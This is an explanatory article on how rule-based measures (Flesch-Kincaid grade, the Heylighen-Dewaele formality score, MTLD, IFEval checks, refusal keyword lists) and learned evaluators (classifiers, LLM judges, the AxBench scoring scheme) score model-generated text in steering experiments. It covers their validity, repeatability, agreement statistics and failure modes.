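# Rule-based and learned evaluators for measuring properties of model-generated text

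## What an evaluator measures, and what "deterministic" and "learned" mean

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers often want to change some quality of that text, for example to simplify its sentences, make its tone more formal, or reduce refusals of harmless requests. Steering is any intervention with that aim. It can be an instruction in the prompt, a change to the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word), the selection of the best of several outputs, or further training. To find out whether steering worked, researchers need an evaluator, which is any procedure that takes a text and returns a score or label for a property such as reading difficulty, formality, toxicity or refusal.

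Evaluators are either rule-based or learned. In a rule-based evaluator, people write the whole scoring rule, for instance as a formula, a word count or a keyword list. In a learned evaluator, the scoring rule comes from fitting a statistical model to data. Learned evaluators include trained classifiers and LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that a researcher prompts to score or label another model's output. Researchers disagree about which kind to trust when measuring a steering result, and some of the confusion comes from using "deterministic" as a synonym for "rule-based".

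### The steering experiment

The basic experiment compares two conditions, called arms. The model receives the same prompts twice, once with the intervention off and once with it on. The evaluator scores both sets of outputs, and the difference between the two average scores is the estimated effect.

Some experiments add a third arm. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do interpretability research, compares completions from the unmodified model, from the model with one internal feature altered, and from the model with a random alteration of the same size. The random arm helps identify effects that any alteration of that size would produce. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the three completions in shuffled order, labeled only A, B and C, so the labels don't reveal which completion came from which arm. It gives each completion two ratings from 0 to 4, one for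 how strongly the target concept appears and one for how well the completion still does the original task.

A single experiment can also use several kinds of evaluator. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) measures conciseness by comparing the length of the steered output with that of the unsteered one. It checks the language of the response with a trained classifier, and counts a success when the classifier gives the target language a probability above 95%. It uses an LLM judge for another metric.

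### The property and the score

Reading difficulty depends on both the text and its readers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, probably the best-known readability formula, estimates it from sentence length and syllables per word, on a scale of US school grades. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives two examples where the estimate is misleading. Readers gave a summary about a breath test for a lung disease an average of 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but the formula puts it at 13.9, which is college level. The summary explains its long medical terms ("a very serious lung disease"), but the formula does not take explanations into account. The formula gives a lower score of 10.0, or tenth grade, to a medical abstract on bile acid in jaundice patients, which is full of abbreviations that are short but that a lay reader could not follow.

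Across the 60 science summaries in the data, the formula's correlation with human ratings was only 0.16, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4.

Cachola and colleagues separate two explanations for such a gap. One is a difference in definition. The formulas come mostly from education, where "readable" means suited to a given number of school years, while people who write plain-language summaries want a non-expert adult to grasp the main point. The other is measurement error, where the definition is right but the score measures it poorly. They find evidence of both. The distinction matters for validity, which is how well a score measures the intended property for a particular use. A grade level could be valid enough for sorting school texts and still mislead in a steering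 experiment. If steering made a model write "ARDS" wherever it used to write "acute respiratory distress syndrome", the grade level would go down while the text got harder for most people.

The same question applies to LLM judges. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a suite for evaluating steering methods, includes a judge that is prompted to rate from 0 to 2 whether a concept is present, regardless of grammar or coherence. A garbled sentence about the right concept can therefore score a 2, which is fine for a score of concept presence but would be a mistake in a score of overall quality. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025), Oliva, Correia and colleagues found the same limitation across two decades of automatic text metrics, from counts of overlapping words to LLM judges, with each metric tending to capture only some aspects of quality.

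### Rule-based or learned, repeatable or variable

An evaluator is deterministic if it always returns the same score for the same text. This is separate from whether it is rule-based or learned, which depends on where its scoring rule came from.

A word count depends on how a word is defined. The documentation of NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing text, includes an example in which three tokenizers (programs that cut text into words) split the same short message about buying muffins. Splitting at spaces gives 14 pieces. The recommended tokenizer gives 18 because it counts full stops and the dollar sign separately, and a third gives 20 because it also breaks the price "3.88" into three. Each count is repeatable. The recommended tokenizer also has a learned part, a model called Punkt that first divides the text into sentences. According to NLTK, Punkt needs training on a large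 collection of text to learn, for example, that the full stop in "Mr." does not end a sentence.

The formality measure has a larger learned part. The Heylighen-Dewaele score is a written formula over the percentages of nouns, verbs, pronouns and other parts of speech in a text, so every word must first be tagged. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how precisely language models follow requests to rewrite a text, used a tagger from the software library spaCy. According to spaCy's documentation, hand-written rules split text into words, but a statistical model trained on labelled examples predicts the part-of-speech tags. The model card for the tagger, Explosion's *en_core_web_sm*, lists an accuracy of 97.25%, or about eight wrong tags in a 300-word text. Not all of these would change the formality score, because the card's figure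 also counts confusions between two forms of a verb, and the formula counts all verbs together. The score is therefore a rule with a learned component, and it still returns the same number for the same text as long as the tagger's version stays the same.

A frozen classifier, whose weights no longer change, is entirely learned but can be just as repeatable. The language classifier in the conciseness experiment, for example, always assigns the same probability to the same text. An LLM judge can work this way too. The judge in *Genesis Steering* (2026) reads the request and the response in one pass and generates no text. Its label comes from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answer letters, which makes the labelling deterministic.

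An LLM judge that samples its answer can give different verdicts on the same text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn; at zero, the program always takes the most likely one. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which raters pick the better of two chatbot conversations. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases.

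| Evaluator | Source of the scoring rule | Same text, same score? |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Written rule, in some software with a learned sentence splitter | Yes |
| Formality formula | Written formula over the output of a learned tagger | Yes, with a fixed tagger version |
| Frozen classifier | Fitted to data | Yes |
| LLM judge that samples | Fitted to data, plus a written prompt | Often not |

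Setting a judge's temperature to zero mostly moves it from the last row towards the third, though not always all the way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, summarise earlier repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Random variation in a judge's scores matters less when the experiment is large and only the average counts. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, a judge running at temperature 0.7 scored 9,045 outputs from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the outputs got the same score every time, and the five averages for any one model differed by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings can also be stable. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) steered a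 model away from flattering its users and checked their judge at three temperatures. The variance of its scores for a single response grew about tenfold, but the correlation between the judge's ranking and the intended ranking stayed near 0.88. Random noise is still a nuisance in a small experiment, or wherever a single response matters.

Repetition does not, however, correct an error that is the same every time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges grade student essays several times each, and found that averaging the repeats made a judge's scores more stable without bringing them to human-level accuracy. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart on average. In a much smaller experiment, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had an 8-billion-parameter judge score 300 short responses three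 times each. The three scores were identical for 97.3% of the responses, but the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were about 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Small, old judges like that one are weak evidence about current ones, but the logical point does not depend on them. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would be perfectly repeatable and worthless.

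### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Most arguments about evaluators depend on counts of right and wrong labels. Suppose a steering experiment is about refusals, and a careful human reader has labelled 100 responses to check the evaluator.

| | Evaluator: refusal | Evaluator: no refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: refusal | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: no refusal | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

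Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the evaluator labels positive. If the human labels are correct, that is 40 of 50 real refusals, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of true negatives that it labels negative, again 40 of 50, or 0.80. (The mean of the two goes by the name of balanced accuracy.)

Human and evaluator agree on 80 responses out of 100. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were labelling at random, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

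$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label. Each rater labels half the responses refusals, so by chance both would say "refusal" a quarter of the time and both "no refusal" another quarter, which makes $p_e$ 0.50. Kappa is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

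The correction for chance can be large when one label dominates. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, two raters both use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Kappa depends on the mix of texts, which causes trouble in steering work. If the same evaluator, with sensitivity and specificity still at 0.80, labels 100 responses of which only 10 are real refusals, it will correctly label 8 of the refusals and raise 18 false alarms. Agreement is still 80%, but kappa drops to 0.35. Since steering is supposed to change how common refusals are, a kappa measured on one arm may not hold for the other.

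Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors. An evaluator that misses 20 of 50 refusals and has no false positives has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1.00. Like the evaluator in the table, it agrees with the human on 80 responses and has a kappa of 0.60. But it reports only 30 refusals, while the evaluator in the table reports 50, the correct total.

Published agreement figures also need some care because they may leave out some items. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop. They describe the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as about equally common, so chance agreement would be near one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa close to 0.78. The rest of the drop is most likely because their agreement figure leaves out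 every item that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

### Why Chang and colleagues chose rules

Chang and colleagues give the argument for rules that matters most for steering when they explain their own design. They wanted to know whether language models change only what a user asks them to change, and they scored reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length with rule-based evaluators. They chose rules because rules are deterministic and auditable, which makes results easier to interpret, and because an apparent steering error might otherwise be the evaluator's error rather than the model's.

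Auditability is a stronger reason than determinism to prefer rules over learned evaluators. Determinism does not favour rules in general, because a frozen classifier is also deterministic, but a frozen classifier has no scoring rule that a person can read. Suppose a model is asked to make a text harder to read, and the formality score rises too. If the score came from a classifier, it might have risen only because the words were longer. If it came from the Heylighen-Dewaele formula, anyone can recount the parts of speech and confirm that their proportions in the text changed, although the tagger's mistakes are harder to trace.

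Auditing the formula cannot show whether readers would find the text more formal. Rules remove much of the doubt about how a score was produced, but not the doubt about whether it measures the property. Chang and colleagues say that their formulas are not authoritative measures, and they call their choice of evaluators "illustrative, not normative". Their framework accepts any function that turns a text into a number, so a well-validated learned evaluator could replace a formula without changing the definitions of steering error. The validation would have to cover the outputs of both arms, because an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary text but poor on steered text would bring back the confusion they chose rules to avoid.

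## How rule-based evaluators compute a score

Chang and colleagues measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length by reducing each text to counts. Pass/fail checks, such as testing for a word limit or searching for refusal phrases, also work from the surface of the text, but return a yes or no. Either kind can go wrong because the program miscounts or because a correct count has little to do with the property being measured.

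### Flesch-Kincaid grade

The formula adds a term for sentence length to a term for word length:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A text of 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence, which adds 7.8 to the score, and 1.5 syllables per word, which adds 17.7. Subtracting 15.59 gives 9.91, or roughly tenth grade. If an editor replaces one full stop with a semicolon, the words stay the same, but the text now has 4 sentences averaging 25 words, and the grade rises to 11.86.

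The semicolon's effect of almost two grades is large. Chang and colleagues rescale each measure so that the middle 95% of their source texts runs from 0 to 1. For reading grade, that range is 2.8 to 12.9, so the semicolon changes the score by 0.19. They prompt for a "slightly" harder text when the target is less than 0.2 away, so the semicolon alone could satisfy such a request.

The weights come from a US Navy study, *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), in which 531 enlisted personnel took a standard reading test. Each person then filled in the gaps in nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, which had every fifth word missing. A passage's measured grade was the reading level at which half the readers got at least 35% of the gaps right. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the 18 grades from sentence length and syllables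 per word.

Kincaid and colleagues describe the result as "specifically for Navy use". Sailors know Navy vocabulary, and the new formulas rated the passages one to one and a half grades lower than the older formulas did, so the grade may be too low for other readers. A constant error does not affect the comparison in a steering experiment, because it cancels when one arm's average is subtracted from the other's. Weights that are wrong for the text are a bigger problem, for example if long sentences hinder the reader less than they did the sailors.

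In the Navy report's own table of 18 passages, the formula misses the measured grade by an average of 2.1 grades, and by more than one grade for 13 of them. This suggests that the report's claim that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade is itself optimistic. A passage on when to salute has a measured grade of 5.8 and a formula grade of 9.3, while a passage on rope has a measured grade of 16.1 and a formula grade of 11.8. The formula was fitted to these passages, so its errors on new text are probably somewhat larger. The grade of a single output therefore means little, but averaging over many outputs helps because the errors go in both directions.

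Kincaid and colleagues knew that a writer can lower the grade level by splitting sentences, and that word length is harder to manipulate. They kept sentence length because it improved the predictions. Adding sentence length to a similar formula, which counts one-syllable words, raised the share of the variation in difficulty that it explained from 41.6% to 57.6%.

### The formality score

In *Formality of Language*, Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) define formal language as language that depends little on context, which is narrower than everyday senses such as polite, ceremonious or impersonal. They compare "I'll see him tomorrow" with "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999". Someone who knows who is speaking, about whom and on what day learns the same from both, but a stranger can understand only the second. Words like "I", "him" and "tomorrow" are called deictic because their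 reference depends on the situation.

Rating every word in a language for how deictic it is would take a very long time, so Heylighen and Dewaele sort whole parts of speech instead. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles go into the non-deictic group. Pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections go into the deictic group (verbs because their tense ties them to a particular time). Conjunctions belong to neither. The score is

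$$F = \frac{(\text{noun} + \text{adj.} + \text{prep.} + \text{article}) - (\text{pronoun} + \text{verb} + \text{adverb} + \text{interj.}) + 100}{2}$$

where each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. In their Dutch data, the non-deictic group makes up 65.76% of the words in newspapers and the deictic group 29.52%, which gives a score of 68.1. For the speech of people without a university degree, the percentages are 34.30 and 54.12, and the score is 40.1.

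In their appendix, Chang and colleagues swap the names of the two groups, calling nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles "deictic" and pronouns and verbs "non-deictic". Their scores are unaffected because they still subtract the pronouns and verbs from the other group, as in the original formula. The mistake would only matter to someone who rebuilt the formula from the group names, because their scores would be reversed.

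Other differences between implementations do change the scores slightly. The tagger that Chang and colleagues used counts "ago" in "three weeks ago" as a preposition and has no category for articles, so they labelled "a", "an" and "the" by hand. The R package *formality* divides by the number of words in the two groups instead of by all words. On the Dutch figures, that would widen the gap between newspapers and speech from 28.0 points to 30.2. Effect sizes from two papers are therefore not directly comparable if the papers used different denominators.

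The formula often gives strange results for single sentences. "I would be most grateful if you could kindly reply" scores 15 because it is full of pronouns, verbs and adverbs. "Free beer at the stadium" has no deictic words and scores 100. One reason is that these texts are so short. Heylighen and Dewaele say that a text needs a few hundred words for a minimally reliable score. The other reason is that they measure only "deep" formality, which is about being unambiguous, and not "surface" formality, which is about observing conventions. They assume that the two usually go together. A model steered to be more courteous could easily become less formal by this measure.

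The formula also ignores which noun or verb a writer chooses. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) gives "How r u?" and "How are you?" as examples of different levels of formality. Both consist of an adverb, a verb and a pronoun, so both score 0 if the tagger recognises the abbreviations. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), which used the score to tell a casual chatbot from a formal one, also mentions that the formula gives slang and technical terms equal weight and ignores punctuation.

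Scores are not comparable across languages either. Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, which removes deictic words and may explain why Italian texts score higher than Dutch ones. Even within Italian, novels score 57.5 with word counts from one frequency dictionary and 63.6 with counts from another. Heylighen and Dewaele suspect that the dictionaries' compilers sampled texts and defined word categories differently, though the texts also date from different periods.

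### Vocabulary diversity and word count

The simplest measure of vocabulary diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because words like "the" repeat, so a long text looks less varied than a short one by the same writer. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) avoids most of this problem by calculating the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop to a fixed level.

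The program goes through the text and updates the ratio after every word. When the ratio falls below 0.72, the program closes the current chunk and starts a new one. In "the cat saw the dog and the", the ratio is 3/4 after the fourth word and 5/6 after the sixth. The third "the" lowers it to 5/7, or 0.714, so the chunk ends at seven words. The score is the average length of the chunks, which *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) describes as word strings that maintain a set level of variation. The usual version counts the words left over at the end as a fraction of a chunk. It also makes a pass from the last word to the first and averages the two results.

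Most of the source texts in the study by Chang and colleagues score between 44.8 and 128.5, so a 40-word text would often not complete a single chunk, and its score would depend entirely on the fraction. For this reason, the study leaves out texts under 50 words, the minimum length at which the measure is considered valid. This restricts the measure's use in steering experiments, where outputs are often a few sentences long.

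MTLD does not account for what words mean. A list of random dictionary words would get an extremely high score because the ratio would hardly fall. A manual that always uses "valve" will score lower than one that switches between "valve", "tap" and "stopcock", although the first is better writing. The software that Chang and colleagues used corrects misspellings and standardizes capitalization before counting, since otherwise every typo would count as a new word.

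Word count has the fewest problems of this kind, because the length of a text is more or less its number of words. But the count still depends on how a word is defined. Chang and colleagues use NLTK's recommended tokenizer, which treats full stops as separate tokens. Unless a later step removes them, splitting ten long sentences into twenty short ones adds ten to the count, even if the rewrite adds no actual words. The effect is small, but it means that making a text easier to read in this way also increases its measured length.

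### Pass/fail checks and keyword lists

Many instructions are simple enough for a short program to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with such instructions. Examples include writing at least 400 words, using a particular word at least three times, using no commas, and giving the whole answer in JSON (a standard data format). Each type of instruction has its own program, which counts the words, searches for commas or tries to parse the JSON, and returns pass or fail. Later benchmarks such as IFBench use the same approach with less familiar constraints.

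IFEval scores each response in two ways. Strict scoring applies the check to the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also applies it to copies that omit the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, or a combination of these, and the response passes if any version passes. Loose scoring is useful because chatbots often open with "Sure, here is your text", which would fail a response that was supposed to start with a given phrase. However, it wrongly passes a response that uses a forbidden word only in the first line, because the copy without that line passes.

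Rules work best when the property is a matter of form. A response either contains a comma or doesn't, and no LLM judge could improve on a program that looks for one. Checks with a threshold are sensitive to small differences in counting. If one tokenizer counts 396 words in a response and another counts 404, the difference would hardly affect an average length, but it changes the verdict when the limit is 400. A pass also shows only that the response met the condition the program tested. A response can pass a check for three uses of "budget" by ending with "budget budget budget."

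Keyword lists apply the same technique to properties other than form, such as whether a response is a refusal. A researcher writes a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI". The program searches the response for each phrase, ignoring case, and sometimes checks only the first few words. If it finds any phrase, it labels the response a refusal.

Both kinds of error are easy to construct. "I'm sorry to hear your landlord kept the deposit. Start by writing to him" is a helpful answer that the program would label a refusal. "That is a question for a doctor" is a refusal that contains no phrase on the list. Punctuation can also cause errors, because "I can't" with a curly apostrophe doesn't match "I can't" with a straight one unless the program converts them first. Adding phrases to the list catches more refusals, but usually also flags more helpful answers. A list's accuracy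 therefore depends on how the model tends to word its refusals.

Chang and colleagues used simple text patterns to remove openings like "Sure, here's" from the rewrites, then used an LLM judge to check whether each rewrite was a version of the same text as its source. The formulas cannot be used for this check because they also produce a reading grade and a formality score for a refusal or an unrelated text. One of the researchers then reviewed every rejection and a random 16 of the acceptances. This process removed at most six outputs from any of the main tests, so it hardly affected the averages, but without it a model could have scored well with unrelated text.

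### When the program miscounts

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends heavily on full stops, because the program uses them to find sentences. The table shows the grade for the same 100 words and 150 syllables at different sentence counts.

| What happened | Sentences found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The writer left out all punctuation | 1 | 41.11 |
| A semicolon replaced one full stop | 4 | 11.86 |
| Nothing went wrong | 5 | 9.91 |
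| The program took "Mr." for the end of a sentence | 6 | 8.61 |

Chang and colleagues ran into the problem in the first row. Some of their source texts were Reddit posts, many of which lack punctuation, so they added a full stop at the end of each paragraph to keep the missing punctuation from inflating the grades. Language models punctuate better than Reddit users, but they often write bulleted lists with no full stops. If steering makes a model use more lists, some programs will treat each list as one long sentence and score the steered arm as harder to read, when it may well be easier.

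Syllable counts cause less trouble. Kincaid and colleagues mention programs that were already accurate to within 1%. In the example, an error of that size would change the grade by 0.18. Programs are likely to do worse on names, abbreviations and numbers, so a text full of them is worth checking by hand.

The main concern with the formality score is tagging errors. If the tagger puts a word in the wrong group, for example by labeling a noun as a verb, the score of a 100-word text changes by one percentage point. Scattered errors tend to cancel out, but they won't if steering pushes the model into a style that the tagger handles badly, such as chat abbreviations or sentence fragments.

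### Agreement with human readers

Cachola and colleagues compared eight readability formulas with human ratings of science summaries. The Flesch-Kincaid grade ranked in the middle, with a correlation of 0.16. Dale-Chall, which counts the words in a text that are not on a list of familiar words, had the highest correlation, at 0.37. Coleman-Liau reached 0.36, and Linsear Write was lowest at -0.06. Five language models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, rated the same summaries and did better than all of the formulas, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

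The Flesch Reading Ease formula, which reached 0.29, uses the same two counts as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, words per sentence and syllables per word. The formulas differ mainly in their weights. Relative to sentence length, Reading Ease gives syllables nearly three times as much weight as Flesch-Kincaid does. Hard words are probably a bigger obstacle than long sentences in science summaries, and the Flesch-Kincaid weights, which come from the Navy, don't fit that. With only 60 summaries, the difference in results could be partly luck.

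A larger study, *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 15 traditional measures and 6 learned ones on five English datasets, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares texts in pairs. Tau is 1 if the measure puts every pair in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows three of the traditional measures and one of the LLM judges, with signs adjusted so that a higher number means better agreement.

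| Dataset | Texts | Flesch grade | Number of difficult words | Word count | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science summaries | 180 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 897 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Explanations curated by people | 117 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| School science lessons | 2,295 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

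The grade formula's performance varies by dataset, from nearly useless on the science summaries to fairly good on the curated explanations. The science summaries come from the same earlier research as those in the other study, so the two low results are not independent. Counting difficult words works better than the formula on four of the five datasets. The labels for the science summaries and the school lessons record the level the writer was aiming at, rather than readers' opinions.

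In the GPT-4 row, which is closest to a steering experiment, word count agrees with the human labels better than the grade formula does, even though it doesn't measure how hard the words are. Belem and colleagues attribute this to a length bias, since people's judgments of difficulty in that dataset correlated with the length of the explanation. If a model writes more whenever it writes for experts, almost any measure that increases with length will appear to be a valid measure of difficulty on its text. Such a measure would stop working as soon as someone steered difficulty and length separately.

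To learn why people found a text easy or hard, Belem and colleagues also coded the reasons raters gave for 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Raters mentioned vocabulary most often, which formulas partly capture through word length. They also mentioned whether an explanation used analogies and whether its topic belonged in a school or a university course, which syllable counts can't capture. A learned evaluator could in principle detect these features, but it may not. One classifier trained specifically to rate readability had the worst average rank of all the measures, behind every formula. Belem and colleagues suggest that it put nearly all the texts in the same class because they were all clearly written.

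All these correlations are across different texts, while a steering experiment compares two responses to the same prompt. A formula could be poor at ranking texts on different topics and still detect a change within one text, or the reverse. Two recent studies have designs suited to testing this. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) uses 100 sentences and 600 simplified versions of them. It correlates human ratings with the simplification's score and also with the difference in score between the original and the simplification. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) uses eye movements instead of ratings, and correlates the change in a formula's score with the change in how easily people read the text.

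The most detailed comparison of the formality score with human ratings is in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (Lahiri, 2015), for which crowd workers rated 7,032 sentences from blogs, news articles and online forums on a scale from 1 to 7. The rank correlation between the formula and the average rating was 0.34 overall, 0.33 for blogs, 0.27 for news and only 0.07 for forum posts. The number of characters in the sentence had a much higher correlation with the ratings, at 0.59. Disagreement among the raters explains some of the formula's low correlation but not most of it, since two separate rounds of rating had a correlation of 0.68 with each other.

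This is a harsh test, because the formula was not meant for single sentences. On large samples it ranks genres about as expected; in English, for example, conversations score 38, prepared speeches 50 and informational writing 61. Lahiri also used a tagger from 2006, and a modern one might do better on the forum posts. But many steered outputs are closer in length to a sentence than to a newspaper, and the correlation of 0.34 is more relevant to those. Length has a higher correlation but would be a worse measure, because a model that had only become wordier would count as more formal.

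## How learned evaluators compute a score

A learned evaluator computes its score using weights, which are numbers (possibly billions of them) set during training. Researchers cannot find the evaluator's mistakes by reading its weights, so they run experiments, such as swapping the order of two answers or padding one of them to see whether the score changes.

### Trained classifiers

Training a classifier starts with examples that already have labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, trained small classifiers called linear probes to detect concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each probe had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. A probe does not work on the words directly. It uses the activations of a language model, Gemma 2, while that model processes the text, which gives a list of numbers $h$ for each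 token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h \cdot w}}$$

A weighted sum of 1.2 gives a probability $p$ of 0.77 that the example contains the concept. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ if the example contains the concept and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. When $p$ is 0.77, the penalty is 0.26 if the concept is present and about 1.5 if it is absent. The penalty grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. A text's score is the highest score among its tokens. Larger classifiers have many layers of weights, but they usually also end by converting a weighted sum into a probability.

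A threshold then turns the probability into a label. The threshold is often 0.5, though the conciseness experiment described earlier required a probability of 0.95 to count a response as being in the target language. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, so it raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

Training rewards any pattern that separates the two sets of examples, including ones nobody intended. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, and the Gemma model that the researchers planned to steer wrote the ones without it, so a probe could do well in training just by telling the two models' styles apart. The test set partly controls for this because it also contains texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in an unrelated sense. A probe that relied on style, or on the word alone, would wrongly flag these texts.

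### LLM judges

An LLM judge usually uses the weights from the language model's general training. The researcher supplies a rubric that describes the property and what each score means, and a program puts the rubric and the text into one prompt. The program can then get the score from what the judge writes or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

AxBench prompts its evaluator to write a short explanation followed by a rating in a fixed format, and a program extracts the rating. In trial runs, Wu and colleagues got much better scores this way than by asking for the rating alone.

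*Genesis Steering*, which makes models refuse more or less often, uses the probabilities from a single pass of its judge, Gemma 2 27B. The judge is instructed to answer with one of four letters: A for refusal, B for compliance, C for off-topic and D for gibberish. For each letter, the program adds the probabilities of two tokens, one with a space in front of the letter and one without, and divides by the total for all four letters. For example, if A gets 0.76, B gets 0.03, and C and D get 0.005 each, the total is 0.80, so A ends up with 0.95 and the label is "refusal". In the experiment, the winning option had an average probability of 0.99 and was below 0.9 for only 3.0% of the responses, although a high probability doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

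Dividing by the total hides the 0.20 that went to tokens other than the four letters. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied what happens when that share is large in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They asked small judges which of two responses was better and told them to answer with one character. Three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. When the program took the more likely verdict token anyway, the verdict nearly always favored the response shown first. Swapping the responses flipped the verdict on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its reasoning.

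The judges' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they were close to chance on these pairs either way. Two other models, from the Llama and Phi families, almost always started with a verdict, so the Gemma judge may not have the problem. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge would have opened with a verdict, which can be measured without human labels.

### The AxBench scheme

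Many steering papers now score their outputs as Wu and colleagues did. The steered model responds to an ordinary instruction, and the judge gives the response 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it includes the target concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

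where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. For scores of 2, 2 and 1, the denominator is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, so the result is 1.5. For 2, 2 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, and by convention the result is 0.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
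| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean suits the way steering tends to fail. A strongly steered model can produce fragments that mention the concept and the topic but make no sense. An ordinary mean would give them 1.33 out of 2, while the harmonic mean gives them 0. Any zero has this effect, and 19 of the 27 possible combinations of scores contain one. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1. When the other two scores are 2, lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces the result by 0.5, while lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces it by 1.5. If ten responses all deserve 2, 2 and 1, but the judge mistakenly gives two of them a 0 for fluency, the average drops from 1.5 to 1.2.

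The instruction rubric measures only whether the response is on topic, so a false answer can get a 2. Under the concept rubric, the judge must ignore grammar and coherence but give the top score only for "more natural integration", so an awkward sentence can lose points for both concept and fluency.

The order of averaging also matters. *Steerable by Design* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of only the instruction and fluency scores for each response, then averages the results across responses. Suppose one response scores 2, 2 and 0 on three qualities, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each quality across the responses first would give 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though each response failed on one quality.

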